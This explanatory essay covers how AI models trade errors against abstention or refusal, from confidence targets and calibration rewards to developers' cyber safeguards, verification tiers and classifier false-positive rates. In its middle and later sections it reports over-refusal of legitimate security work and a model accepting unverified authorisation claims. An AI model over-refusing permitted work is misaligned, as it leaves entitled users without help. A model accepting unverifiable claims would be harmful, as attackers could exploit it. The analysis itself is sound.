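The expected score from answering is positive when c × (1 − t) is more than (1 − c) × t, which simplifies to c > t. So answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence, c, exceeds the target, t, which is a version of Chow's rule. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1/(1 − t) points, so a target of 90% suits a user for whom a wrong answer is ten times as bad as no answer.

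In an invented example, two models take a test of 100 questions. Both answer 60 correctly without guessing. The cautious model abstains on the other 40, and the bold one guesses and gets 4 right.

| Target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Cautious model | Bold model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −44 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −260 |

(The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make guessing pay above 67%.)

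Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which depends on the application and its users. They consider this impractical to work out for every test, so they would accept somewhat arbitrary penalties as long as the instructions state them. A single model could then do best at every penalty, which isn't possible when the penalty isn't stated, because the model's level of caution can't be matched to it.

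### Do models follow a target?

Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models follow a confidence target stated in their instructions. They suggest comparing a model's accuracy and errors across targets. A model that follows its instructions should answer fewer questions at a 90% target than at a 50% target, and more than 90% of its answers at the higher target should be right. A model that answers the same questions at both targets is not adjusting to the target.

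Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Mythos 5.1 shows that the choice of target can affect whether a model scores higher than its predecessor. On factual questions to be answered from memory, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, it corresponds to a target of 50%. With no penalty for errors, the newer model would score higher, while at a target of 90% the older one would lead by a wider margin. The result doesn't show whether either model would become more careful if a user asked it to.

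Training may have to change as well as testing. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a 2025 paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warns that rewarding a model only for right answers often makes its confidence less reliable. In the method it proposes, the model gives an answer and a confidence, and the reward combines correctness with a Brier score for the confidence. For example, a right answer with confidence q could earn 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one −q². A model with a 10% chance of being right then does best to guess and report 10%. Users can discard any answer whose confidence is below their own target, so the developer doesn't have to choose a target for them. The paper reports that this method improves both accuracy and calibration.

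Even if models follow a stated target, its main weakness for agents with unequal costs is that it treats all wrong answers as equally bad, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the forager sets a target of 90%. The app can call a mushroom "edible" when it is 95% sure, although eating it would cost him 1.2 units on average and asking the expert only 0.5. When the app is 60% sure that a mushroom is poisonous, it has to say "I don't know", although "poisonous" would be more useful. He needs a different target for each label, at least 98% for "edible" and 50% for "poisonous", which are the two ends of Chow's range.

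Long answers are another difficulty, because a biography with one wrong date and a biography with ten both count as errors unless the grader allows for degrees of error. A model can also express doubt without saying "I don't know". Giving a mushroom's name with a warning, as in Quesma's follow-up test, is safer than giving the name alone and more informative than giving no answer. And a target can't help a model that is 95% confident in answers that are right only 70% of the time.

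### Giving the costs to the model

A developer can also make the costs an input to the model. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and Josip Djolonga proposed *loss-conditional training*, which trains one network to handle a family of losses. *Optimizing for ROC Curves on Class-Imbalanced Data* (2024) explains that they wanted to avoid training many nearly identical models, such as image compressors that differ only in how small they make the file.

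For a mushroom classifier, training would repeat these steps:

1. Draw a cost weight at random, such as 99.
2. Give the network that weight together with the photograph.
3. Calculate the loss using the same weight, and adjust the network to reduce it.

After training, each user enters their own weight, and the network should give the same output as a network trained with only that weight.

Like other cost-weighted training, this can improve on after-training adjustment only if the network can't match the true probabilities. It also requires the right kind of network. *Loss-Conditional PINNs for Parametric PDE Families* (2026) gives the formula for the first layer of a network with measurements x and weights λ:

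z = Wₓx + W_λλ + b

For a fixed λ, the added term only shifts the constant b. In a linear model, this moves the boundary without changing its slope, so it wouldn't help in the example from *Omnipredictors*. In a deeper network, the shift passes through later layers, so it can also change the boundary's shape.

Researchers have since used the method for classification when one class is rare. *Optimizing for ROC Curves on Class-Imbalanced Data* applies it to a loss with three adjustable settings to improve a whole range of the ROC curve at once. *Training Over a Distribution of Hyperparameters for Enhanced Performance and Adaptability* (2024) describes a similar system that draws new settings for each small batch of training examples. In that system, the developer tunes the settings after training. Because these settings aren't any particular user's costs, the system is only indirect evidence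 that users could enter their own costs.

The 2026 paper uses the method on *physics-informed networks*, which learn to satisfy the equations of a physical system. The method seems more promising for these networks and for image compression than for ordinary classification. Multiplying a network's output by a number can't sharpen a heavily compressed picture, so the network must be given the user's priorities before it starts.

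The developer still has to decide which weights to draw during training, and that choice again implies a particular population of users. If the weights run from 1 to 100, the network may not behave sensibly for the forager who enters 1,000. If most of the draws are near 1, the network will mostly learn to serve people like the photographer.

### When the harm falls on someone else

All these methods let users choose their own costs, which works as long as users bear the consequences. Now suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with breaking into a computer system. A hobbyist may be curious, a security worker may be testing their own company's defences, and a criminal may be planning an attack. The positive class is a harmful request, so a false positive is a wrong refusal and a false negative is wrongly given help. These costs are invented:

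| | Hobbyist | Defender during an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of a wrong refusal | 1 | 500 |
| Cost to others of wrongly given help | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Threshold for refusing | 0.001% | 0.5% |

If a request has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, helping has an expected cost of 100 units. The chatbot should refuse the hobbyist, who loses almost nothing from a refusal, and help the defender.

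Users can't set these thresholds themselves. A criminal bears none of the 100,000 and would set the cost of wrongly given help at zero, and even an honest hobbyist has little reason to enter the full amount. Someone else has to set the costs, and at present that is mostly the developer.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic sells one model with two sets of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards against risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these in Mythos for people and organisations it has vetted.

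Fable's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A *probe*, which examines the model's internal signals, screens every conversation and passes on anything related to cybersecurity to a second AI model. The verdicts of the probe and the second model together determine whether the request is blocked. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests, which reduces the loss from a false positive. If Opus's help reduced the defender's loss from 500 to 100, the threshold for blocking would fall from 0.5% to 0.1%.

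In a post about the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as ransomware, which Fable should always block;
- high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), which security professionals also need;
- low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems, many of which it should allow;
- benign uses, such as fixing a known flaw.

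According to the post, whether a high-risk request is legitimate depends on who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and Fable can't check either. The company also described a deliberate "safety margin", within which the classifier blocks some harmless requests to avoid missing harmful ones. It has kept a wider margin for Fable 5.1 than for its less capable models. This matches the threshold formula, under which the margin should widen when a miss becomes more harmful and the harm from a refusal stays the same.

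Fable 5.1 now lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to lack the source code.

### How often the safeguards are wrong

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that less than 5% of sessions triggered the model's safeguards on average. An average like that can hide a heavy burden on a few users. If 4% of sessions were security work and all of them triggered the safeguards, while only 1% of the others did, the overall rate would still be just under 5%. Security researchers did complain, and SC Media reported that one at IBM said Fable rejected "any request that could be tangentially cyber related". When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a stricter classifier, it acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging.

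Later updates went the other way. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August change cut the number of requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1. Both figures are relative reductions, so they don't show the error rate before or after the change. A 60% cut could take the rate from 10% to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%. Part of that cut also comes from the decision to allow searches for vulnerabilities rather than from a better classifier.

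According to the system card, Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" a test of harmful cyber requests, which implies that they caught all or nearly all of them. On defensive coding, they blocked significantly less than Fable 5's classifiers but more than Claude Opus 5's.

The card gives exact rates for a broader test covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. This test excluded the production classifiers, so it measures only the model and its written instructions.

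| Fable 5.1 | Harmful requests answered without helping the harm | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without instructions, for software developers | 94.67% | 0% |
| With the instructions used on Claude's website | 99.53% | 0.34% |

The instructions prevent about 49 harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests and cause about 3 refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. Whether they are worth using depends on how common harmful requests are. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, they are worth using only if a harmful answer is more than about 70 times as bad as a refusal. Anthropic graded answers to the harmful requests strictly, counting as harmful many that discouraged drug use but included practical details, so the true benefit may be smaller.

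### Checking who is asking

A person's stated purpose is weak evidence because an attacker can claim the same purpose. Suppose 1% of the people who ask for some kind of help are attackers and the rest are defenders dealing with an attack. If 90% of the defenders and 80% of the attackers say they are defenders, the claim lowers the chance that the person asking is an attacker only from 1% to 0.9%. That is above the defender's threshold of 0.5%, so the chatbot should refuse. If an identity check passes 95% of the defenders and 2% of the attackers, the chance that someone who passes is an attacker falls to 0.02%, and the chatbot should help them.

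The check has to be stricter when the possible harm is greater. It would be good enough for a harm of 100,000 units even if 47% of attackers passed, but for a harm of a million units, no more than about 5% could pass.

Models themselves are poor at this kind of check. Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, according to the system card. Anthropic therefore checks users outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October 2026, has three tiers, which cover Mythos 5.1 and several other models:

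| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | responding to attacks, analysing malware | organisations and individuals | two days |
| Red Team Access | authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | organisations, for up to 75 users | two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | organisations, for up to 25 users | none |

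Individuals need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations applying for the higher tiers must confirm that they run background checks, and Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier with the US government. Approved users may still have some requests wrongly refused.

A user's identity is an imperfect guide to their purpose, since an approved employee can turn dishonest or have their account stolen. Anthropic therefore bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. It also requires secure logins and generally keeps records so that it can look for misuse. An approved security firm needs separate permission to use the model in work for its customers, and those customers may not send requests to the model themselves.

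Verification also takes time, and defenders need the system most during an attack. A hospital that first applies on the day criminals break in may wait two days for the lowest tier. The system therefore works much better for defenders who expected to need it than for those who didn't.

### OpenAI's limits on Astra

OpenAI uses similar checks. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with identity checks for individuals, team access for companies and an invitation-only tier for some researchers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. In August, the company added two tiers to Daybreak, its programme for defenders. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for authorised defensive work, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*. Daybreak Red is for approved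 specialists whose work includes penetration testing and checking whether exploits work, UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* reports.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has tighter limits because it was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" level of cyber risk. At release, it would review code for security but not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Only a small group of testers got access to its full cyber abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that they include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name them. OpenAI plans to widen access through Daybreak Blue once it is confident in the model's behavior.

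Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had already met high refusal rates across the leading models, but gives no figure.

### Counting the costs to third parties

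Harm from wrongly given help counts only to the extent that a refusal would have prevented it. If attackers could do 80% of the damage with other tools, helping one adds 20,000 units of harm instead of 100,000, and the defender's threshold rises from 0.5% to 2.4%. Anthropic applied this reasoning to Fable 5, which was meant to block searches only for vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't find. The argument gets weaker if every developer relies on it, because each can then point to what the others have released.

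Wrong refusals can hurt third parties too. If the defender protects a hospital, the cost of refusing should include the harm to patients whose treatment is delayed. Raising that cost from 500 to 5,000 would raise the original threshold from 0.5% to about 5%.

The developer has different incentives toward these groups. A refused customer may take their business elsewhere, and Fortune reports that OpenAI considers sales for cyber defence a critical source of revenue. The victims of an attack are often not customers. A developer that counted only its own lost sales and legal and reputational risks could set a threshold that left other people exposed, or one so cautious that defenders went without help.
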